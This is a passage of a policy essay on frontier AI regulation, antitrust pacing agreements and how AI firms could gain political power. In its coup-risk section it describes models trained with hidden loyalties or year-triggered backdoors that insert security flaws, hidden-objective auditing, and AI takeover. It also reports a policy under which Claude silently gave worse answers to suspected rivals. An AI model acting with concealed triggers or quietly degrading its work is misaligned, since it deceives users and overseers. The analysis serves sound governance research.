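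Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Suppose a safety programme costs $30 million a year whatever the size of the firm. Anthropic, with annualised revenue of $65 billion, would spend about 0.05 per cent of its revenue on the programme, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 30 per cent. On this theory, leading firms would favour rules that impose high fixed costs on every firm, especially rules requiring what they already do.

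Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists", also from 1983, takes its name from bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the legal shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Yandle's theory predicts that AI firms will join safety campaigners in supporting rules that restrict rivals, but not rules that mostly burden the leading firms.

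All three theories concern who gains from a rule, which doesn't settle whether the public gains too. Inspection could help the big meatpackers and also make meat safer.

### Whom the laws would bind

The main laws and proposals all exempt small firms, which leading firms would be expected to oppose if they wanted to burden small rivals. These measures include California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; SB 53, a milder law he signed a year later; and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026.

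| Law or proposal | Computing used in training | Financial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53, heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than 10^25 operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research above $1 billion a year |
| FRONTIER Act, top tier | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion in AI development over three years |

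Anthropic also supported Illinois's SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei groups it with SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

Under the thresholds in the table, a new company would owe little or nothing until it was large, so the rules would not "strangle new companies in the cradle", which is what The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* warns regulation will do. They could more plausibly hurt mid-sized challengers. The same $30 million programme would cost about 6 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $510 million, but only 0.6 per cent for one at the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion threshold. Anthropic's lower thresholds would therefore cover more challengers, at a size where compliance takes a larger share of their revenue. Anthropic's revenue figure matches the one in SB 53,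 so there is no need to suppose that it chose the number to hurt anyone.

Anthropic also wants officials to review the criteria every year and eventually replace computing thresholds with capability tests, according to The Decoder, because dangerous models will probably need less computing over time. This makes sense for safety, and it would also bring followers under the rules as catching up took less computing.

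Accounts of Amodei's November proposals differ on which companies the rules would cover. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a law for frontier companies only, while Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes one for companies at or near the frontier. This matters because the leading firms' most serious challengers are, by definition, near the frontier.

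### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Frontier developers would assess risks whenever they begin to train a new model or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit the models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
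3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. For the first 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work.
5. Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Some of the plan fits capture theory badly. The second principle would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs. Amodei also says that states should be free to go further than federal law, and that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", as quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A firm seeking protection would normally want a single weak national rule and a shield against lawsuits. The plan also goes further than Anthropic's current practice. The company is testing a 14-day waiting period,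 according to Mynavi News, and the legal minimum would be more than four times as long.

The waiting period's effect on competition would also depend on which firms it binds. If only Anthropic had to wait 60 days, it could easily lose its place, since the median leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. If every leading firm had to wait, their order might hardly change, and the firm in front could stay there with less effort.

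Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts this. Anthropic would have to change little, while xAI, which got an F from the Future of Life Institute, would have to change a lot. But any useful safety rule costs a careless firm more than a careful one, so a better test for protectionism is whether a careful newcomer could comply at a reasonable cost. That depends on details Amodei leaves open, including the values of the capability thresholds.

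Export controls match the prediction most closely. Amodei supports the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which would restrict China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to put all three into the annual defence bill. The bills would make computing power scarcer for companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose cheap open models compete with Claude. The national-security case for the controls is serious, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a longstanding critic of big technology companies, supports all three bills. Anthropic's commercial interest is still a reason to rely on other people's evidence for that case.

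OpenAI's position has changed more. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, as did Google and Meta. The bill would have covered few other companies, so its costs would have fallen mainly on these three. Their opposition therefore fits Yandle's account, but not the idea that leading firms always want regulation. By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules. Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said it supported the FRONTIER Act and a similar Senate proposal, adding "whatever we can get through", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

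As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. OpenAI, which had fought a strict state law, was supporting a federal bill that would have limited such laws. In November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If OpenAI supports the new version as strongly as the old one, that will be some evidence that it wanted more than relief from state laws. Malone reports that OpenAI had also endorsed four pending California bills, which also suggests this.

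American lobbying disclosure forms show which bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse, cites a Washington Examiner report that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act. This agrees with what Lehane said in public.

Yandle's prediction about coalitions has held up better than the simpler forms of capture theory. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, says that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and third-party audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Such a coalition would also form if the rules were simply sensible. It has not yet produced a federal law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*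 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is still unclear what they will do about AI.

### Amodei's exchange with Gavin Baker

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker argued that distributing AI widely might be a better way to deal with its risks than regulating it, because he thought regulation would concentrate the technology. He also said Amodei's warnings could lead to restrictions on data centres and make AI less likely to benefit people broadly.

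Amodei called this a "false choice", according to The Tribune. He said that fair institutions can restrain companies and protect individuals, and that lawmakers can put heavier burdens on the most advanced developers than on smaller challengers. He cited SB 53 and SB 1047, which both exempted companies below certain thresholds. He argued that smaller firms have more room to catch up if regulation slows only the leaders.

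He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because building and running the best models takes so much computing. Open weights help spread capabilities, but someone who downloads a large model still needs chips to run it. The market data support him on this. Nvidia and three cloud companies dominate the supply of computing, and publishing a model's parameters doesn't change that.

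Baker's worry is more convincing for open-weight developers close to the frontier. Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach it. This makes sense for safety, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. But these models are also the cheap substitutes that Stigler would expect the leading firms to restrict. Much would depend on who ran the tests. Amodei likes Hassabis's idea of an oversight body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA and have seats on its board, although a government agency supervises it. If OpenAI and Anthropic had seats on a similar body, they would have a say in whether a rival's model could be released.

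### Why critics call pacing a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Members of a typical cartel agree to produce less so that they can charge more. AI companies that agreed to delay their next models would also be holding back a product, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as a restriction on output or innovation.

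Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without asking whether they did any good. They judge others under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Even then, arguing that an agreement protects public safety doesn't help much. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because the law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public. An AI company that said competition leads to unsafe models would be making a similar argument.

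Some kinds of cooperation are riskier than others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several, including joint safety tests, incident reports, shared computing for safety work, and agreements to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. An agreement to pause is riskier than joint testing because its purpose is to restrict competition, whereas companies that test one another's models can still launch when they like.

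The American Conservative points out that a joint slowdown would let the leading firms cut their spending without fear of being overtaken. Anthropic spends roughly $13 billion a year on computing for purposes other than paid use. If a slowdown cut that by a quarter, the company would save more than $3 billion a year. It would save that money even if its leaders wanted the slowdown only for safety.

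The magazine compares Amodei with Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who proposed during the Depression that trade associations keep prices high. Swope's plan exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees, so an exemption for small firms doesn't prove that a scheme is harmless. But a cartel struggles to last if outsiders can expand. If only the leaders slowed down, followers would catch up and take their customers. The cartel theory therefore works only if something also holds the followers back, such as export controls on Chinese firms and tests for open models near the frontier. Amodei supports both, so a competition authority should judge his proposals together.

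Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption and that the companies' requests sounded "like moat digging". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that smaller technology companies also have doubts. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

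The companies don't seem to agree on what they need. Amodei wants a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Lehane said in September that OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. If Koenig is right, at least some companies want much more than Amodei has asked for in public.

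### What the Banks–Schiff bill would exempt

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an exemption in July. Their press release presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese firms that copy American models by distillation, but the bill is broader. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information and help one another with certain security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. The risks include theft or distillation by China and other named adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that improves itself in a dangerous way.

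To qualify for the exemption, companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay and describe the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove this, or if the delay was likely to increase the overall risk.

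These are real limits, but there are some weak points:

- The companies would need only to give notice. The department would not have to approve the plan, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.
- The notice would stay secret. A customer or start-up harmed by a pact could still sue, but might never learn that the pact existed.
- The explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to sharing information and assistance. A summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) says without qualification that these practices stay illegal. A delay meant to divide a market would probably fail the exclusive-purpose test anyway, but the drafters could easily have applied the ban to both parts.

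The exclusive-purpose test would be hardest to apply to distillation. Suppose three companies agreed to sell their best models only to trusted partners for six months, so that Chinese laboratories couldn't copy them. The agreement would reduce a listed risk and also protect the companies from cheap imitations. A court could hardly separate the two purposes, because the same restriction serves both.

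Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill. Its authors' institute advised the sponsors, but the paper gives good evidence that current law discourages useful work. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance, but this often takes months. Federal agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

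The bill's backers include both Google and Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. This is the kind of alliance Yandle described. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year.

### Narrower ways to cooperate

Several current and former officials think antitrust law already lets companies do most of what safety requires. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited any laboratory with a concern to come in for a meeting. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks companies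 have more room to coordinate than one might assume from the argument over a waiver (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for letting AI companies share information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could exchange technical details of cyberattacks without much antitrust risk, as long as they didn't share prices, output or business plans. Just Security objects that this kind of statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, which is why Congress followed it with a law in 2015. A similar law for AI could cover information about distillation, dangerous capabilities and incidents, but not joint delays. This would give the companies legal certainty for the least controversial part of the bill.

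The 2014 approach would not let firms agree on the pace of development, since a launch date is part of a firm's business plans. Mondaq notes that the approach doesn't necessarily settle questions about pace or release timing. Kanter says that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, which is true of many safety measures. But Gan's model suggests that one company slowing down alone achieves little, so Kanter's answer doesn't address the main reason for wanting an agreement.

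Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself. If a statute required every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the companies would not have to agree on a delay among themselves. They could lobby for the statute together, since American antitrust law generally doesn't punish competitors for jointly petitioning the government. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's legislative plan to the exemption. If Congress wants to allow joint delays in the meantime, it could require the Justice Department's approval, a fixed end date, and publication of the agreement once the danger has passed.

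### Who sets the pace, and who checks

Karpf would object to much of this even if no company gained from it. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He also expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder it, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock-market listing.

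Amodei answered part of this in his November essay, where he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asked for compulsory rules like those for aircraft and drugs. But he still chose the five principles, and legislators with few experts of their own may start from his draft. Karpf prefers the approach of Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the government could use existing law much more aggressively against dangerous products.

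A company needs nobody's permission to slow its own work, and Anthropic's six-week delay takes no choice away from the public. But setting the pace for everyone else affects rivals, patients waiting for treatments and people who never agreed to the risk, so elected officials have a much better claim to make that decision. The current president rejects a slower pace, so leaving the decision to elected officials may for now mean no slowdown at all, which is a difficulty for Karpf.

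Karpf's doubts about embedded evaluators are more practical. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf says that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside its staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. If evaluators earn the same as the staff, he expects the money to come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

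The American Conservative says that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It gives no amount, and METR's own accounts would be better evidence than a hostile magazine. Even if the claim is right, a grant from such a foundation is a weaker tie than a fee from Anthropic itself. The magazine also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, but it gives no details of the contract. If the figure is right and the money is for evaluation, Accenture could lose about $200 million a year by displeasing Anthropic, and the experiment with auditors found a bias even when the client was imaginary.

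The FRONTIER Act would deal with some of these problems. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, the bill has rules on conflicts of interest, and a congressional watchdog would examine the market for assessors every year. amuse worries that too few organisations would qualify, and that long waits for an assessment could work like a ban. Since only the largest developers would need a licensed assessor, a shortage would delay Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first. A challenger would be affected only after spending $10 billion, though by then it might be the leaders' most serious rival.

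Developers would still hire their own assessors under the bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer would rather have the government review the most advanced models itself. An agency could also assign the assessors and pay them from a levy on developers. American bank supervision works similarly, since national banks pay fees to their regulator but don't choose their examiners.

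## How a leading firm could gain political power, and whether other arrangements are safer

Licences, audits and waiting periods only work if a government can still stop a leading firm that ignores them. Some AI risk researchers think governments could lose this ability. Because this has never happened, they argue from scenarios in which a chain of steps ends with a company, or a few people inside it, holding power that nobody can take back. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible and which step would be easiest to block, but not how likely the outcome is. Each added detail makes the scenario more vivid but less probable, because it is one more thing that has to happen.

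### From a few months ahead to far ahead

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software companies already use it to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to catch fraud committed at machine speed, and the police may need it to stop assassins using drones. Eventually, she thinks, every country's military would depend on AI to defend against everyone else's AI.

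At present a government that distrusts one AI company can buy from another, because the leading companies are within a few months of each other. Cotra thinks this could change once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is three months ahead and that automated research makes progress ten times faster. The leader would automate its research three months before its rival, and in those three months it would make as much progress as used to take 30 months. The rival's model would then be 30 months behind at the old pace, instead of three.

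The company could then sell its AI or keep it. If it sold the AI to the government, the police and the army would rely on a single supplier, and nobody else would have a system good enough to check whether the AI was obeying the government or the company's chief executive. As Cotra puts it, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". If the company kept the AI, it might use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. In both cases the AI does what its makers want, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

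The most doubtful step is from faster research to an enormous lead. Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments. Rivals can hire the leader's staff, copy its methods or steal its model. If automation only doubled the speed of progress, a three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the earlier pace, slightly less than the average gap between American and Chinese models. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is closer to this case than to the tenfold speedup. Cotra herself says the outcome depends heavily on how fast the takeoff is.

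### How a few people could turn AI on their own government

A leader who wants to seize power or ignore an election needs help from soldiers and officials, some of whom usually refuse. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could do these people's work, so the leader would no longer need their consent.

The simplest danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. If AI systems replaced soldiers and civil servants and obeyed that leader, he or she could give illegal orders without worrying that anyone would refuse. A head of state is better placed to do this than a chief executive, because a head of state already has an army to automate. But a company would have built the systems and helped decide whom they obeyed. Amodei similarly fears that there could be too few "fingers on the button" if a handful of people could operate a whole army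 of drones.

Someone with access to a model's training could also give it a hidden loyalty, making it behave normally until it had an opportunity to help them. If that model then helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have shown that part of this is possible. In 2024, Hubinger and others at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A year later, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team with only a customer's access failed. The hidden objective was not loyalty to a person, and real plotters would try harder to conceal theirs. But a government that buys AI from a company would have the same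 limited access as the team that failed.

The remaining danger is that a small group could have capabilities nobody else can use. A developer's staff have its newest model before customers do. If that model were far better than anything on sale at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy, the few people allowed to use it would have an advantage that outsiders might not know about.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought that human plotters would also make it easier for AI to take over by itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily have other people watch it. If that is right, people who worry about AI escaping control and people who worry about tyrants should want many of the same precautions.

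A firm can also gain political power legally. Amodei warns that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their tens or hundreds of millions of users. He also worries, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that there is so much money and power in AI that leaders will be tempted to play down its risks. AI companies and their leaders already seek influence through lobbying and political donations. According to News Anyway, Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In February it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation, while Brockman has helped to fund one that opposes strict state laws. The two groups may partly offset each other's influence, but politicians now have reasons to please at least one of the companies.

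### Why a government may still be stronger

AI companies mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", as Amodei puts it, so building most of what an AI dictatorship would need would be illegal for them, or at least look very suspicious. A company that designed a new weapon would still need factories, materials and somewhere to test it. AI companies' data centres are too big to hide and need a lot of electricity. The companies also depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud services, and a government can give orders to those suppliers as well as to the companies.

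The US government had Claude Fable 5 suspended in June 2026, which shows that a frontier firm can't defy the government today. The suspension is weaker evidence that a firm couldn't do so if its AI ran the country's defences, because switching that AI off would leave the country undefended.

Governments also have to notice the danger and want to act. Dependence on one supplier can grow through a series of reasonable purchases, with no single moment when an official would think to send in the police. Amodei similarly argues that nuclear weapons may not deter an attacker who relies on surveillance and propaganda, because it may never be obvious when to retaliate. It is also hard to see how a government's nuclear threat could work against a company in its own country.

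Rivals are the other main obstacle to a corporate takeover. As long as several firms have similar models, each can examine what the others sell, and customers who become suspicious of one firm can switch to another. Rivals would protect the public much less if the leader's advantage grew as Cotra fears.

Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The president's officials might then decide what values the AI had and when the company could release it. This is a serious objection to Cotra's scenario, but nationalisation isn't reassuring either, because the power would still exist and the officials holding it might be no easier to check than a company. Nationalisation is also a problem for the leadership claim, because a careful firm can build a powerful system and then have no say in who controls it.

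If a short lead could become permanent power, as in these scenarios, it would matter enormously who was in front, which supports premise 2. But the same possibility undermines premise 6, because once nobody could remove the leader, the public could rely only on the leader's character. Sutskever and Brockman made a similar point to Musk in 2017.

### What Amodei and Altman say about firms like theirs

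Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the groups he fears might misuse powerful AI, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is "somewhat awkward" for him. The order makes sense today because the Chinese government already has a police force, an army and a record of repression, but it makes less sense after a fast takeoff, when the company with the best AI might have the most power.

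He also says that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is unlikely to be good enough for AI companies. He suggests that they publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accounting for it, and not to use their products for propaganda. All three are sensible, and the promise about computing power is the most useful because it applies to the company's own executives. According to Angelo, he said in a podcast interview that there was "a certain randomness" to which people end up leading companies like his, which is a good reason not to give such people lasting power.

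In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better. He adds that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI on their own. That same month, after an arson attack on his home, he wrote that the idea of "being the one to control AGI" was like a ring of power that "makes people do crazy things" (PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*). He proposes sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring (The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*).

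But access to OpenAI's models does not give customers power over OpenAI. They rent the best models, and the company can change them, raise the price or refuse service. Anthropic drew criticism in 2026 for a policy under which Claude might silently give worse answers to people who appeared to be using it to train competing systems. It reversed the policy, but Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the real problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make.

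Altman has also kept the option of changing course. In his statement of principles, he says OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of people's freedom to use AI for more "resilience". He later said on a podcast that trading liberty for safety had always been "a long-term net loss", as quoted by News Anyway. He could be right to make exceptions in an emergency, but OpenAI would decide when there was one.

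### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has tried to answer this worry by giving outsiders power over its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of five people with no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A special class of shares lets the Trust elect some of Anthropic's directors. The original plan let it elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). The board now has seven members. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

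Anthropic's trustees could not dismiss Amodei themselves if they thought he was abusing his position. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the prospectus for the company's share sale gives them power only over the directors they elect. They would have to persuade those directors to dismiss him, or replace them with people who would.

The founders control most other votes. Founder LLC, a company, holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and the majority decides, so any four can outvote all the public shareholders. This still spreads power more widely than some rivals do. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX, whose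 AI arm makes Grok, concentrated power in Musk when it sold shares to the public. But Anthropic's founders have worked together since they left OpenAI and share many beliefs, so they may not restrain one another much.

The Trust's independence is limited. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so outsiders have no vote. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety. The board has a safety and risk committee, which currently consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell (a former Trump White House official), neither of whom is an AI researcher.

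The Trust is Anthropic's main independent check, but because it controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock-exchange rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

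Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms. This would slow a hostile buyer who wanted to replace them, but it is also likely to make them less responsive to ordinary shareholders.

As far as is publicly known, the Trust has appointed directors but has never used its power against the founders' wishes. If it did, the outcome would probably depend on the employees, who could vote with the founders or threaten to resign. Anthropic selects its staff partly for belief in its mission, and many of them trust Amodei. If he and the trustees disagreed about whether an order was safe or legitimate, the trustees would need to explain themselves quickly and convincingly to thousands of employees. They would be in a stronger position if they received reports directly from embedded evaluators and could publish what they learned.

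### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's Trust, because it can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's business. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. But the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and most of them also sit on the company board they are supposed to oversee, so they might have to oppose plans they had approved as company directors.

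OpenAI's earlier structure was tested in 2023, when the non-profit's directors dismissed Altman. They had the legal right to remove him but lacked the support of staff and investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more success in 2025, when talks with them helped to keep the non-profit in formal control. They probably did better because they were elected officials who didn't depend on OpenAI and could take it to court. This one company's history suggests that people oversee a firm better from outside, where it can't replace them and its staff can't ruin them by leaving, than from inside.

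### Limits on who may command the models

Directors learn about most decisions after they are made, so another approach is to limit what anyone can tell the AI to do. Cotra suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them to do otherwise. Anthropic has partly done this. Its constitution for Claude, a description of how the model should behave published in January 2026, says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

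The principle is a good one, but Anthropic wrote it, trains the model to follow it, and could train a later version to ignore it. To be sure that it hadn't, outsiders would need to inspect the training of every model, including those the company never sells. A model also can't always tell whether an order is lawful, particularly when a government is changing the law to suit itself. An AI that always obeyed the law would stop a chief executive from staging a coup more reliably than it would stop an elected leader from dismantling a democracy by gradually changing the law.

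Cotra also proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. No firm could then keep a decisive capability to itself, and rivals and governments could see what it had. But some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone. For two months, Anthropic used Mythos Preview itself but limited outside access to selected partners. Under this rule, it would have had to put the model on sale or stop using it.

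A less strict version might let the company sell a dangerous model only to vetted customers, including its competitors and several government agencies, as long as its own staff had no better access. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also help, because it would stop a firm from immediately using a much better model to extend its lead. Cotra acknowledges that both rules depend on someone outside the company checking what runs on its computers.

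### How the alternatives compare

If no firm can be trusted with a decisive lead, the alternatives are to give that lead to someone else or to prevent anyone from having it. Each of the main alternatives reduces some dangers and increases others.

| Arrangement | Accidents | Misuse by outsiders | Abuse of power by those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rival firms | Racing leaves less time for safety | One badly guarded firm is enough | Rivals can expose and replace each other while they stay level |
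| One state-backed project | Less racing at home, perhaps more with China | Fewer targets, but a more valuable one | The greatest danger, since one group controls both the AI and the state |
| International body | Could set one pace for all its members | Depends on the members' security | Governments share control, but there is still one thing to seize |
| Open-weight release | Nobody can recall a flawed model | The greatest danger, since users can remove safeguards | Less for the developer, but owners of chips still have an advantage |
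| Public computing power | More independent researchers looking for faults | Depends on who gets access | Less, if the government can't choose the users |

The world now has **several rival firms**. In the race models, more competitors usually mean more danger, and every extra project is another chance for someone to build a system that nobody can control. But several firms are harder to capture than one, and competition gives each of them a reason to sell its best models instead of hoarding them, and to expose a rival's misconduct. A binding rule on pace would keep these benefits while reducing the pressure to rush.

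**A single state-backed project** would remove most of that pressure at home. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note, gives the fullest comparison and argues that nobody should be very confident that centralisation would be good. Pooling all Western computing power might give America a longer lead over China, and so more time to be careful later. But China might centralise its own efforts in response, or try to slow America down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A bureaucratic project might also innovate less. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would find it politically hard to pause.

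The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer buildings, staff and computer systems to protect than several would, unless it grew bigger than all of them combined. It could also use the government's best defences, but it would attract the most determined spies. Forethought concludes that centralising would do more to keep dangerous models away from minor groups than from China.

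Forethought's main objection to a single AI project is that it would concentrate power. Merging the existing projects would leave fewer independent people with the expertise to detect a hidden loyalty in an AI, and the merged project would have little commercial reason to share its best AI with the public. It would also work closely with one president. Its designers could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, or by banning it from lobbying and buying media companies. But the project could abandon these policies more easily than a firm can ignore its competitors. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good.

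There is also a moral objection to centralising, even if the people in charge were kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that someone who depends on a master's goodwill is not free, however well the master behaves. A project able to overpower everyone else would put all of humanity in that position. Its leaders would probably also get worse over time, because needing other people's cooperation is a large part of what keeps powerful people decent, and they would no longer need it. The project would also attract people who wanted power for its own sake. Someone could accept all this and still think centralisation was the least bad choice, for example because it was the only way to slow AI development, but they should recognise what would be lost.

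**An international body** might be more legitimate, because no single country would own the AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, and its note *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours such a project and includes a plain-English draft treaty. The series describes most of this as work in progress, with no plans to continue it. The practical difficulties are severe. If China joined, the members would have to share control with a government that several of them fear, and if it stayed out, the body would look like one side in a race. A 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy failed because neither superpower trusted the other. Governments can also agree with each other while ignoring their own citizens, so elected parliaments would need some power over the body.

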